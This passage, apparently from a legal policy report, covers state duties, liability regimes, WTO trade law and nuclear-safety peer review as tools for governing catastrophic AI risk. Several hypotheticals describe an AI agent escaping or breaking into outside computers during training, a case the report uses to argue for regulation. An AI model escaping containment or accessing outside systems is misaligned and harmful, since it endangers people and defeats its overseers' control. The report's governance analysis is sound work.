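A host state is not responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot escape its duty to prevent harm by believing an optimistic developer. It must also try to find out which activities are dangerous.

Disagreement among experts does not remove the duty either. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the ICJ held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". That standard is easy to meet for catastrophic AI risk, since some leading researchers and developers have warned of it.

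It is harder to say how much care an uncertain risk requires. The 2001 articles combine the probability of harm with its size. Suppose one expert thinks a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people abroad, while another puts the chance at 1 in 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 on the first estimate and one on the second. Both experts may be well informed, and the articles give no rule for choosing between their estimates.

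### Causation and shared responsibility

A state can break some of these duties without causing damage. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road it built beside a river on its border with Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Nicaragua won only a declaration that Costa Rica had broken the law. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* finds the court's decisions ambiguous on how procedural duties, such as assessing environmental impact, relate to the duty to prevent harm.

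To win compensation, an injured state must link its losses to the host state's failure. This may be possible after an AI agent escapes, because the developer's records can show where it went. It would be much harder after a deliberate epidemic, because the attacker might have used several open-weight models, any of which could have given the same help. Scientists can estimate each country's share of greenhouse gas emissions, but they have no comparable way to divide responsibility for an epidemic among AI models.

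Responsibility may also fall on several governments. In the earlier example, a French company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates, in a data centre owned by an American company. The 2001 articles put the duty first on the state where the activity takes place, which here would probably be the Emirates. If staff in Paris direct the training, part of the activity also takes place in France. The American government has a weaker link to the training, through its power over the data centre's owner. If someone in a fourth country uses the model for an attack, that country may have failed in its own duty to stop them.

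When several states have jurisdiction, the articles require each to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly. The articles do not divide the work among those states, but a new treaty could, by naming the state that must act first.

### The case that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They begin with the *precautionary principle*. In the version adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle has spread to public health and technology and now covers AI.

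Another argument relies on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from private threats as well as from their own officials. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for significant harm abroad caused by activities on its territory. On this argument, these decisions together would require a host state to supervise AI developers to protect foreigners too.

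Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the precautionary principle is unclear and that lawyers dispute its status as customary law. Some of the human rights cases they cite also support their argument less than they suggest. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The argument is therefore weakest where it extends a state's duty to protect its own residents to foreigners.

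At one point, Druzin and colleagues propose keeping AI products off the market until developers understand the possible harm. That would come too late to prevent an accident during training or testing, but the broader duty to license and supervise dangerous activities could apply from the start.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat technology leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such warnings also strengthen the claim that a catastrophe is foreseeable, but they do not establish which precautions the law already requires.

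### Who could enforce the duty?

A host state might claim that voluntary audits and company reports are enough, and a critic would struggle to refute this using a phrase as vague as "good Government". But the vagueness also allows the standard to become stricter as knowledge improves. The International Law Commission decided against listing the covered activities because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

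The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China, where nearly all frontier training takes place, has accepted it in general. Druzin and colleagues see human rights bodies as a more promising route, but complaints against these two countries are hard to bring there too. The United States does not let individuals bring complaints against it to the UN Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty the committee oversees.

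Under the 2001 articles, if the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can call for an impartial fact-finding commission. The states need only consider its findings in good faith, and no state has to take part unless it has agreed to the procedure.

States have seldom enforced the no-harm rule, even after serious accidents. No country brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union over the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Later that year, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland polluted the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed in due diligence. The rule can therefore help a government in negotiations, but a threatened country cannot rely on it to stop a training run.

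### Why compensation is not enough

Compensation can give developers a reason to be careful. But a company with assets $W$ that causes damage $D$ can pay no more than the smaller of the two. If the chance of an accident is $p$, the company's expected payment is

$$p\min(D,W)$$

while the expected damage is $pD$. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion. It would therefore reject a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would save everyone else far more.

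For nuclear power, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. They direct claims to the operator, so victims do not have to work out which supplier was responsible. A similar rule for AI would help people injured by a model whose developer, cloud provider and user are in different countries. They need this help because, as Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, essential gaps remain in the liability of model developers.

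The nuclear conventions also let countries limit how much the operator pays. Under the updated Paris Convention, the operator must be liable for at least €700 million per accident, and a supplementary agreement uses public money to bring the total to €1.5 billion. Unlimited liability does not ensure that the operator can pay. Japan set no limit on the Fukushima operator's liability but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover. After the 2011 accident, claims ran into trillions of yen, and the government had to support the company so that it could pay.

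In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines nuclear liability and other compensation schemes as possible models for AI. Private insurance can work when victims and losses are easy to identify, but larger disasters may require a government to act as insurer of last resort. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private technological risks, and warns that catastrophic AI harm could exceed any single state's capacity.

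Governments could pool their money, and insurers could demand better security before they agreed to cover a developer. Both measures would help after an accident the size of Fukushima, but in a worldwide catastrophe, the countries paying into the pool would be among the victims. The Commission preferred prevention because money often cannot restore what people have lost. For the largest AI risks, a host state would have to require precautions before training begins.

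## May a country refuse AI models because of how they were trained?

A country that has no authority over a foreign training run still controls its own market. It could refuse any model that was trained carelessly, hoping that the developer would take more care in order to sell there. Trade lawyers call this a *process and production method* (PPM) rule, meaning a rule about how a product is made. WTO law allows some PPM rules, within limits set mostly by disputes about tuna, shrimp, seals and palm oil. Those limits probably leave room for a carefully written rule about AI training.

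### Methods that leave a trace

Lawyers call a limit on how much pesticide apple farmers spray *product-related* because excess pesticide leaves a residue that a customs laboratory can measure. They call a rule against drowning dolphins while catching tuna *non-product-related* because the canned tuna is the same either way.

Some of what happens in training affects the model that is sold, but some of it may not. A model that learned how to make a virus more contagious normally still has that ability when the developer sells it, and an importing country can test for it. But suppose an agent breaks into outside computers during training, and the developer stops it, repairs the training environment and restarts from an earlier copy of the weights. The model that goes on sale may be just like one from a run in which nothing went wrong.

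| What the developer did | Trace in the model on sale |
|---|---|
| Trained it on detailed material about pathogens | Yes, the ability persists |
| Gave agents internet access during training | Usually none |
| Guarded the weights badly | None |
| Kept a more dangerous model for internal use | None, since that is a different model |
| Skipped the safety tests | None, but hidden dangers are more likely |

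Skipped tests are the hardest to classify because they don't change a model's weights but leave everyone ignorant of what the model can do. Similarly, food regulators inspect slaughterhouses because they can't test every piece of meat.

In a book chapter also called *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Anupam Chander (2021) borrows a further distinction from the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz. A PPM rule can be based on how the firm made the product, the law of the country where it was made, or the firm itself. An importer could therefore refuse a model because agents had internet access during its training, because the host state does not license training runs, or because the developer guards its other models badly. The choice matters legally because judges have been most suspicious of rules that require other governments to pass particular laws.

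### Is a training rule a technical regulation?

The TBT Agreement applies to *technical regulations*, mandatory rules that lay down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement* explains that such a rule must also apply to an identifiable product or group of products. A training rule that meets this definition must not discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than its purpose requires, and must normally follow international standards where suitable ones exist.

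The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has read "related" to mean that a method must be closely enough connected to a product's characteristics. A ban on training with pathogen data would probably meet this test, because the data shape what the model can do, but a ban on giving agents internet access during training probably would not.

Two recent panels (the WTO's judges of first instance) read "characteristics" more broadly. In examining EU rules on which biofuels count towards renewable energy targets, they treated a fuel's eligibility as a characteristic of the fuel. The EU won on most points but told other members, in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025* (2025), that this approach was "unduly broad". By the panels' reasoning, a lawyer could argue that "safely trained" is a characteristic too, and the agreement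 would then cover far more training rules.

Governments already discuss AI laws under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021, and in March 2022 China objected to the draft's wide definition of AI and to regulators' access to source code. But the agreement covers only goods, so it clearly applies to a robot with a model inside, and much less clearly to a model that customers use over the internet.

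### Discrimination and import bans

The main treaty on goods is the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), which dates from 1947 and is now part of WTO law. Three of its articles could stand in the way of a training rule:

- Article I requires a country to give every WTO member's products the best treatment it gives to like products from anywhere.
- Article III forbids treating imports worse than like domestic products.
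- Article XI forbids import bans and quotas.

A law that bars all carelessly trained models, including domestic ones, is more likely to fall under Article III than Article XI, even if customs officers enforce it at the border. The importing state would then argue that carefully and carelessly trained models are not "like" products. That argument will probably fail if the two perform identically and compete for the same customers.

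In the dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body held that a rule breaches Articles I and III if it reduces the competitive opportunities of like imports, whatever its purpose. Howse, Langille and Sykes (2014), in *Sealing the Deal*, worry that this makes many ordinary safety and environmental laws unlawful unless an exception applies. A European rule for the largest training runs would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, because Europe has no developer of that size. Chander similarly warns about rules that apply only above a size threshold that no local company reaches. An importing state should therefore expect to need an exception.

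### From dolphins to turtles

Article XX of the GATT sets out general exceptions for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", measures necessary to protect public morals, and measures that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources. A country that relies on one of these exceptions must also satisfy the article's opening clause, called the *chapeau*. The country must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or without good reason between similarly placed countries, or that uses the stated purpose as a cover for restricting trade.

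At first, GATT panels left almost no room for rules about how imports were produced (PPM rules). In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and crews caught both in their nets. American law banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins compared with the American fleet over the same period, so Mexico could not know in advance whether it was complying.

Mexico complained, and a GATT panel found that the embargo was an unlawful import ban (GATT, 1991). It held that Article III covered only rules about tuna as a product, and that Article XX did not let a country protect animals outside its own jurisdiction. *The Collision of the Environment and Trade* (Housman and Zaelke, 1992) describes the resulting controversy over what the decision meant for other American environmental laws.

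In 1994, a second panel ruled on the embargo against Mexico and on an "intermediary" embargo (the term used in *Dolphins and Tuna*) against countries that might resell embargoed tuna. It accepted that a country could sometimes protect resources abroad, but not by using a trade ban to force other governments to change their policies. GATT members never adopted either panel's report, so neither was binding.

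The Appellate Body took a different approach in 1998. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless the nets have a *turtle excluder device*, a grid with an escape hatch. The United States required the devices on its own boats from 1987 and, under a 1989 law called Section 609, banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles in a comparable way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. According to *US–Shrimp*, a commentary on the dispute, the United States did not explicitly contest that its ban breached Article XI, and relied entirely on Article XX.

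The panel had reasoned that if one country could tie market access to another's policies, every country could, and exporters would face conflicting demands for the same product. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this as a general rule. It said a measure is not automatically disqualified for requiring exporters to follow the importing country's policy, because such requirements may be common among the measures Article XX permits. It also found that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the ban was a reasonable way to conserve them.

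The United States still lost, because of the way it had applied the law:

- Officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever their own waters were like.
- They turned away shrimp that crews had caught with the right device if the country concerned had no certificate.
- The government negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants before imposing the ban.

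The United States then changed its guidelines so that a country could be certified for a programme "comparable in effectiveness", even one that did not use the devices. It also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia argued that the ban was still a unilateral demand. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed and upheld the ban, on the condition that the United States kept negotiating in good faith, though it did not have to reach an agreement. In an essay on the rulings, Robert Howse reads them as a fundamental departure from the approach in the dolphin cases.

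A training rule could follow the 2001 approach closely. The importing state would set the result it wants, such as preventing agents from accessing external systems during training, and let a developer in Texas or Hangzhou show that its own method works equally well. The state would explain any refusal and invite further evidence. It would also have to try to negotiate with the United States and China before excluding their companies.

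### Seals and public morals

The EU banned most seal products in 2009, mainly because Europeans objected to the cruelty of commercial hunts. It made an exception for products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. This exception covered virtually all seal products from Greenland but few from Canada or Norway. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the Appellate Body accepted in 2014 that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but found that the EU had not justified how the exception worked.

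Howse, Langille and Sykes explain the faults in the indigenous-hunt exception to the EU's ban on seal products. The EU had done nothing to improve animal welfare in indigenous hunts, the wording could allow products from some commercial hunts, and officials had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use the exception. The EU rewrote the exception in 2015 and kept the ban.

The Appellate Body's ruling on the EU seal ban helps a country that wants to refuse models on moral grounds, for instance because the developer trained them on stolen medical records. The Appellate Body did not require the EU to treat every form of animal suffering alike, so a government would not have to regulate every careless industry before it regulated AI. But the seal ban concerned the morals of European consumers who might buy the products. The Appellate Body left open whether a country may restrict trade on moral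 grounds that concern only what happens abroad.

### What if the importer is exposed too?

The shrimp case raised the same question about territory. Sea turtles migrate, and all five of the protected species occurred in American waters, although not every population did. The Appellate Body found "a sufficient nexus", or connection, between the turtles and the United States. It declined to say whether Article XX has a territorial limit, because this connection was enough to satisfy whatever limit there might be.

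The importing country's connection to the harm is closer with catastrophic AI risk than it was with turtles, because the country would be protecting its own residents' lives from dangerous conduct abroad. It could rely on the exception for human life and health without claiming any interest in foreign territory.

The palm oil cases support this reading. When fuel companies buy palm oil, farmers may clear forest elsewhere to replace the lost food crop, which releases carbon. The EU limited how much crop-based fuel could count towards its renewable energy targets and classified palm oil as a high-risk source, phasing out its eligibility by 2030. Malaysia and Indonesia complained, and *Biofuelling up*, a study of the disputes, describes how the panels drew on climate law to find a sufficient nexus between the EU and its objective. The EU argued that because climate change is global, a policy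 that limits emissions anywhere also concerns EU territory.

The panels asked whether the EU's distinctions had a reasonable basis and did not require a strict or quantitative link between European demand and emissions, according to *欧盟关于棕榈油和油棕作物生物燃料的某些措施(DS593和DS600)* (清水 [Shimizu], 2026). This standard could help a government that cannot say how much a particular training practice adds to the chance of catastrophe.

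Catastrophic AI risk differs from climate change in two important ways. First, scientists can measure emissions and broadly agree on their effects, while experts disagree by orders of magnitude about catastrophic AI risk. Second, the EU was regulating the effects of its own consumption, since more European demand for palm oil means more land planted with palms. European subscriptions also help pay for the next AI training run, but a company with customers elsewhere might carry out the same run without them.

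That second difference matters because the exception for life and health covers only "necessary" measures. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body said that an import ban must be apt to make a material contribution to its goal. The importing country must also have no reasonably available alternative that would restrict trade less. A developer might suggest testing the finished model instead. This is a good objection to a rule about pathogen data, because a test can reveal the ability that the data produced, though perhaps not reliably, but it doesn't work well against a rule about containing agents during training, because testing the finished model can't protect anyone from an escape that happened months earlier.

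### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or come "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country alone decides when the exception applies. In 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel disagreed and held that judges may check whether an emergency exists.

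The panel thinks careless training by a company in a friendly country would hardly qualify for the exception. The exception would fit better if a hostile government had stolen a model's weights and was offering access to it abroad. Benifei warns that if countries use security restrictions often and without time limits, others will respond in kind, and smaller economies will pay more for technology they have little influence over. A government that needs other countries' cooperation on AI safety has another reason to prefer Article XX, which requires an explanation that others can examine.

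### When the model is a service

Most customers use frontier models online, so the relevant treaty is probably the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Downloaded weights are harder to classify, and WTO members have never settled whether digital products are goods or services.

The duty to treat all WTO members alike applies to nearly every service. But the duties to open a market and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones apply only in sectors where a country has made commitments. Chander counts at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing. Most of these commitments date from the 1990s, but the Appellate Body has interpreted general terms in them to cover later technology. A country with commitments on data processing but not on medicine might be free to keep out an AI doctor, since the service as a whole is medical diagnosis.

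If a commitment applies, a complete ban on the AI service may count as a quota of zero, which the agreement forbids. A rule that admits any supplier who meets a training standard looks less like a quota, but it could still disadvantage foreign suppliers. The importing country would then turn to the exceptions in Article XIV, which also cover public morals and human life or health and have a similar opening clause.

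Services law is in one way more favourable to a training rule. Countries often regulate how suppliers work, because customers cannot easily judge a service before they use it. They license doctors and engineers on the basis of education and require accountants to follow set procedures. Chander views demands that AI decisions be explainable in the same way. But these rules protect the customer, and Chander's main reason for checking foreign AI, that it may not suit local conditions, is also about protecting customers. Volvo's system for detecting large animals, for example, at first failed to recognise kangaroos because of the way they jump. A training rule aimed at a worldwide catastrophe protects everyone, including people who never use the service. No WTO judge has decided how the exceptions apply to such a rule.

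### Who would decide a dispute?

A country that loses before a WTO panel can now usually prevent a binding result by appealing. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

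The United States has also appealed to the non-functional Appellate Body. In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled against tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act that depended on the use of American-made content. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed in February, at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, argues that the case exposes contradictions in the debate over WTO reform, since members that demand new limits on other countries' subsidies have broken the existing ones.

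Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against a European rule on AI training. The United States has not joined, so it could not count on such a ruling and might retaliate instead. In 2026 it imposed duties of 25% and 12.5% on many Brazilian goods after investigations under its own trade law, one of them about forced labour. The threat of such duties may deter an importing government more than the risk of losing a case.

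### Carbon and copyright

The EU already conditions access to its market on how foreign firms make their goods. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism, which entered its definitive phase on 1 January 2026, covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the greenhouse gases that producers emitted in making these goods. A steel beam from a coal-fired plant may be identical to one from a cleaner plant, so this is a rule on non-product-related processes and production methods (PPMs).

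The price follows the EU's own carbon market, and the importer can deduct any carbon price that the producer has effectively paid at home. Suppose a tonne of steel caused two tonnes of emissions, the European price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the producer has paid €30. Once the EU has fully phased in the charge, which it plans to do by 2034, the importer would owe

$$2\times(80-30)=\text{€}100$$

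The producer can lower this bill by polluting less. To use the producer's actual emissions, an importer needs an accredited verifier to confirm them, normally after visiting the plant. Without verified figures, the importer must use default values, which the EU sets high enough to discourage producers from hiding their emissions. Russia opened a WTO dispute over the mechanism in May 2025.

An AI version of a carbon border charge could charge more for models from developers that don't allow audits. WTO members long refrained from imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that this moratorium has lapsed. Still, a charge suits carbon emissions better than catastrophic risk, because an extra tonne of emissions does a small and roughly known amount of damage, while nobody can put a sensible price on raising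 the chance of a pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point.

The closest precedent in AI law concerns copyright. The AI Act requires a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors reserve their works from text and data mining. According to Recital 106, this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place, so a company that trains in Nevada under more permissive American law still needs a policy that respects European authors' reservations.

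A recital explains a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and lawyers dispute how far Recital 106 extends European copyright abroad. Even so, the EU has linked market access to how developers train models in other countries, and a law could use the same technique to require developers to contain agents or secure weights. The stated reason for the copyright rule would be less useful for defending a safety rule. Recital 106 aims to stop companies from gaining a competitive advantage through lower copyright standards, and a rival government would quote that as evidence of protectionism.

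### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The best-known trade measures against a worldwide danger are in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed outside could have kept producing them and taken over the customers of countries that stopped. Article 4 therefore restricted trade between members and non-members in stages:

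1. From 1990, members banned imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-members.
2. From 1993, they also banned exports of these chemicals to non-members.
3. From 1993, they banned imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. Members that had formally objected to the list were exempt.
4. By 1994, they had to decide whether they could feasibly ban products that factories had made *with* the chemicals but that no longer contained any.

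A non-member could escape these bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls and had supplied the data to show it, so the rules depended on a country's conduct as well as its membership. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals normally had ten extra years to phase them out, and from the early 1990s a fund helped them pay for alternatives. Every UN member state had joined by 2009. The trade bans and the funding worked together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

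The fourth measure never took effect. Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, which then evaporated. A customs officer could check a refrigerator for CFCs but could not tell from a finished radio how the factory had cleaned its parts. In 1993 the parties decided that a ban on such products was not feasible.

A careless training run may do harm where the model is made and leave no trace in the finished product, as a factory's cleaning solvent can. An importing state can test a finished model for months and learn a good deal about its abilities, but the tests can't show whether agents escaped during training, who had access to the weights, or what the developer's other models can do. Even a complete copy of the weights would not contain that information.

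### Proof from the place of training

Evidence about training has to come from where it happened. Useful evidence includes logs of what the agents did, lists of who had access to the weights, and incident reports. But a developer that has covered up an accident can also edit its logs, so an importer would want someone independent to interview staff and compare the company's records with the data centre's. The inspector could be an accredited auditor, like those used for steel plants, or the host state's own regulator, if it issued certificates that importers trusted.

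An importing state has no right to send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host government's consent. It can, however, require proof of careful training and refuse entry to the model without it, so it need not prove that the training was careless. The carbon border mechanism takes the same approach when it applies default emissions values to producers without verified figures. A fair requirement would accept different kinds of evidence and protect trade secrets, especially any that would help someone steal the model's weights.

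The host state could still forbid its companies to cooperate, and it might have understandable reasons if the data centre also does military work. Auditors must also arrive early, because a developer that starts recording only after a training run cannot recover what its agents did during the run.

### Protectionism and poorer exporters

Governments can easily present protection for local companies as concern for safety, and the palm oil disputes give reason to worry about this. Indonesia challenged both the EU rules and a French tax arrangement that excluded palm oil fuel. Argus Media reports that the panel found the French arrangement discriminatory because France did not apply the same taxes to domestic rapeseed and soybean fuels that could replace palm oil fuel. The panels also found fault with how the EU prepared and administered its scheme. MPOC's *EU palm oil ban*, from the Malaysian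 palm oil industry, points to possibly outdated figures from 2008 to 2016 and flaws in the criteria for low-risk palm oil.

The same cases suggest how to answer the objection. The panels let the EU keep its main policy but condemned the parts it could not justify. An importing country could apply its training rule to domestic companies from the same date, publish its reasons and include foreign experts on the body that reviews evidence. If a rule exempts a national champion, other countries should treat it as protectionism. These safeguards are less reliable while the losing side can block a binding ruling.

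Poorer exporters complain instead about discrimination and exclusion. Indonesia at Melbourne expects more countries of the Global South to examine climate-linked trade rules for disguised discrimination, and calls for these countries to have a say in setting the standards. Benifei notes that complex AI rules can shut out developing economies whose regulators have little capacity, leaving markets to companies with the resources to comply with several costly regimes.

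This burden would currently be small for companies that train models, because a rule limited to the largest training runs would apply almost entirely to wealthy companies in the United States and China. The burden would be much heavier for a software firm in Nairobi that builds on an American model and has to prove to a European customer how the American company trained it. The rule should therefore require proof from the original developer, once per model, and let every firm that uses the model rely on it. If poorer countries begin to host large training runs, wealthy importers could help pay for auditors and secure facilities, as they paid for alternatives to CFCs. The carbon border mechanism shows that importers may not offer such help unless it is negotiated as part of the agreement.

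Countries might also make conflicting demands, a problem that worried the original shrimp panel. A manufacturer can fit a different plug for each country, but a developer can't afford to repeat a frontier training run for each market. If Europe required companies to disclose their logs and the United States made it illegal to disclose them, no single run could satisfy both. But if large markets make compatible demands, one careful run can satisfy all of them.

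### When would a refusal make anyone safer?

A country that refuses a model with a dangerous defect protects its residents from harm the model would have caused. Refusing a model because it was trained carelessly comes too late to protect anyone from the training itself, so it can only work by persuading the developer to behave differently next time.

Let $M$ be the yearly profit a developer expects from the markets that apply the rule, and $K$ the yearly cost of obeying it. If the developer cares only about profit, it complies when

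$$M>K$$

Suppose care and audits cost the developer $3 billion a year. If a country that brings it $200 million in annual profit refuses its models alone, the developer won't change its practices, and the country will lose access to the models. If twenty such countries act together, they put $4 billion at stake, so the developer would comply. The cost of compliance, $K$, may be much larger if the developer believes that extra care would make it lose the lead in a race.

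A developer could also comply too narrowly, by training one model carefully for sale in Europe while continuing riskier experiments elsewhere. Steel producers can respond similarly to the carbon charge, sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest in other markets. To prevent this, the importing country would have to require developers to train all their frontier models carefully, including those they never sell.

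That condition is harder to defend in law. The American shrimp ban failed in 1998 partly because it excluded safely caught shrimp based on the country they came from. A carefully trained model from a careless developer is in much the same position. The importing state could reply that the developer's other models endanger its own people, and that it is regulating the company's conduct rather than dictating another government's laws. This reply is strong when the danger is loss of control or theft of weights, but no ruling has tested it.

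A developer that sells nothing in the countries applying the rule, like the careless developer in country C described earlier, has an $M$ of zero, so those countries have no sales to refuse.

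## What has peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety achieved?

A country cannot use market rules to control a developer that sells nothing there. Governments faced a similar problem in 1986, when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over countries that had no say in how it was run. More than 50 countries then helped to draft the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the closest existing case of states answering to one another for a dangerous activity at home. The parties accept in the preamble that accidents can have effects across borders, but reaffirm that responsibility for safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". Each host state regulates its own plants, and the other parties may read about how it does so and ask questions. The separate liability conventions described earlier cover compensation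 after an accident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, organises the meetings. It is better known for checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but it has no inspectors under this treaty.

### What a host state must do

The treaty covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Unlike most import rules, many of its duties apply before a plant has produced anything.

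| Articles | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Pass the laws it needs to carry out the treaty, and report on them before each review meeting |
| 6 | Review existing plants, then upgrade unsafe ones or plan to shut them down |
| 7–9 | License and inspect plants, fund a competent regulator that is separate from anyone promoting nuclear power, and give the licence holder the main responsibility for safety |
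| 10–15 | Ensure that operators put safety first, have enough money and trained staff, allow for human error, check quality, assess safety throughout a plant's life and limit radiation |
| 16 | Test emergency plans, and give nearby states the information they need to make their own |
| 17 | Assess each site, and consult neighbours that a new plant is likely to affect |
| 18–19 | Require several layers of protection and tested technology, and make operators report significant incidents to the regulator |

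Article 6 requires a party to urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to an unsafe plant. If the party can't bring the plant up to standard, it should close the plant as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of the country's energy needs and of the social and economic effects. A government that depends on an old reactor for electricity therefore has a legal argument for keeping it open for years.

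Under Article 17, neighbours can ask for enough information to judge how a proposed plant might affect their own territory. They cannot veto it.

Many of the other duties require the parties to take "appropriate steps", because the parties chose general principles over detailed technical standards. The IAEA publishes detailed standards, but countries follow them voluntarily. The treaty has no sanctions and, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, no provisions for verification. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they consult each other at a meeting.

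### How a review works

In an overview, *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, the IAEA describes the peer review as "non-coercive". The most recent cycle ran as follows:

1. In September 2024 the parties elected a president and arranged the review meeting.
2. By 1 September 2025 each party had to submit a national report on how it meets its duties and what it has done about problems that reviewers raised before.
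3. By 15 December the parties sent written questions and comments on one another's reports.
4. By 16 March 2026 each party had to answer.
5. In April the parties met in Vienna and spent the first week in seven groups, each a mix of countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Countries presented their reports and took more questions. Each group then agreed, by consensus, on a review of every country in it.
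6. In the second week all the parties adopted a public summary and a list of common issues to cover in their next reports.

The discussions are confidential, and parties may also withhold commercial secrets and information about national security. The public summary gives the number of problems the groups identified but doesn't match them to countries.

### The tenth review meeting

By April 2026 the treaty had 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. According to the parties' *Summary Report* (2026), 37 of them had nuclear plants that were running, under construction or permanently closed, and 87 took part in the review meeting. Gaps in participation were mostly among countries without plants.

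| What parties failed to do | How many | Which of them have plants |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | 11 | None |
| Submit a national report | 13 | None |
| Submit the report on time | 11 | China |
| Ask any written questions | 33 | Kazakhstan and Mexico |
| Respond to questions about their own report | 3 | Bangladesh |

Bahrain's or Mali's absence does little harm, since neither has a reactor that could endanger anyone. Mexico, which runs two reactors, attended and reported but asked other countries no questions. Kazakhstan closed its only power reactor in 1999. Bangladesh is the most worrying case because it is building its first plant, and questions are most useful while a country can still change how it builds and regulates a plant.

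Most parties took the written stage seriously. They asked 5,481 questions, an average of 56 for each party, and received answers to all but 79, mostly on time. Only 12 national reports were on the IAEA's public website when the meeting took place, though some parties had also published theirs on national websites. The IAEA puts the rest online 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. This is more open than in 2010, when a report stayed confidential unless its government chose to release it.

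The review groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions, fewer than one suggestion per party. They also praised 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. Outsiders can't tell whether the groups made so few suggestions because the plants are safe or because reviewers were reluctant to criticize. The parties themselves noticed that different groups used different methods to judge.

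The parties complained that a "relatively high number" of them had only partly met their review obligations, a problem presidents of earlier meetings had also raised. However, attendance was not unusually low, at 89% in 2026 compared with 91% in 2005, 85% in 2011 and 96% in 2017, according to NTI's records.

One party told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its duties because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The summary doesn't name the country, but a footnote records disagreement over the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in 2022. The treaty makes the state with jurisdiction responsible for safety, and a review meeting can do little when another state's army holds the plant. Some parties have voluntarily helped keep affected installations safe.

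### Fukushima, and a reactor outside the treaty

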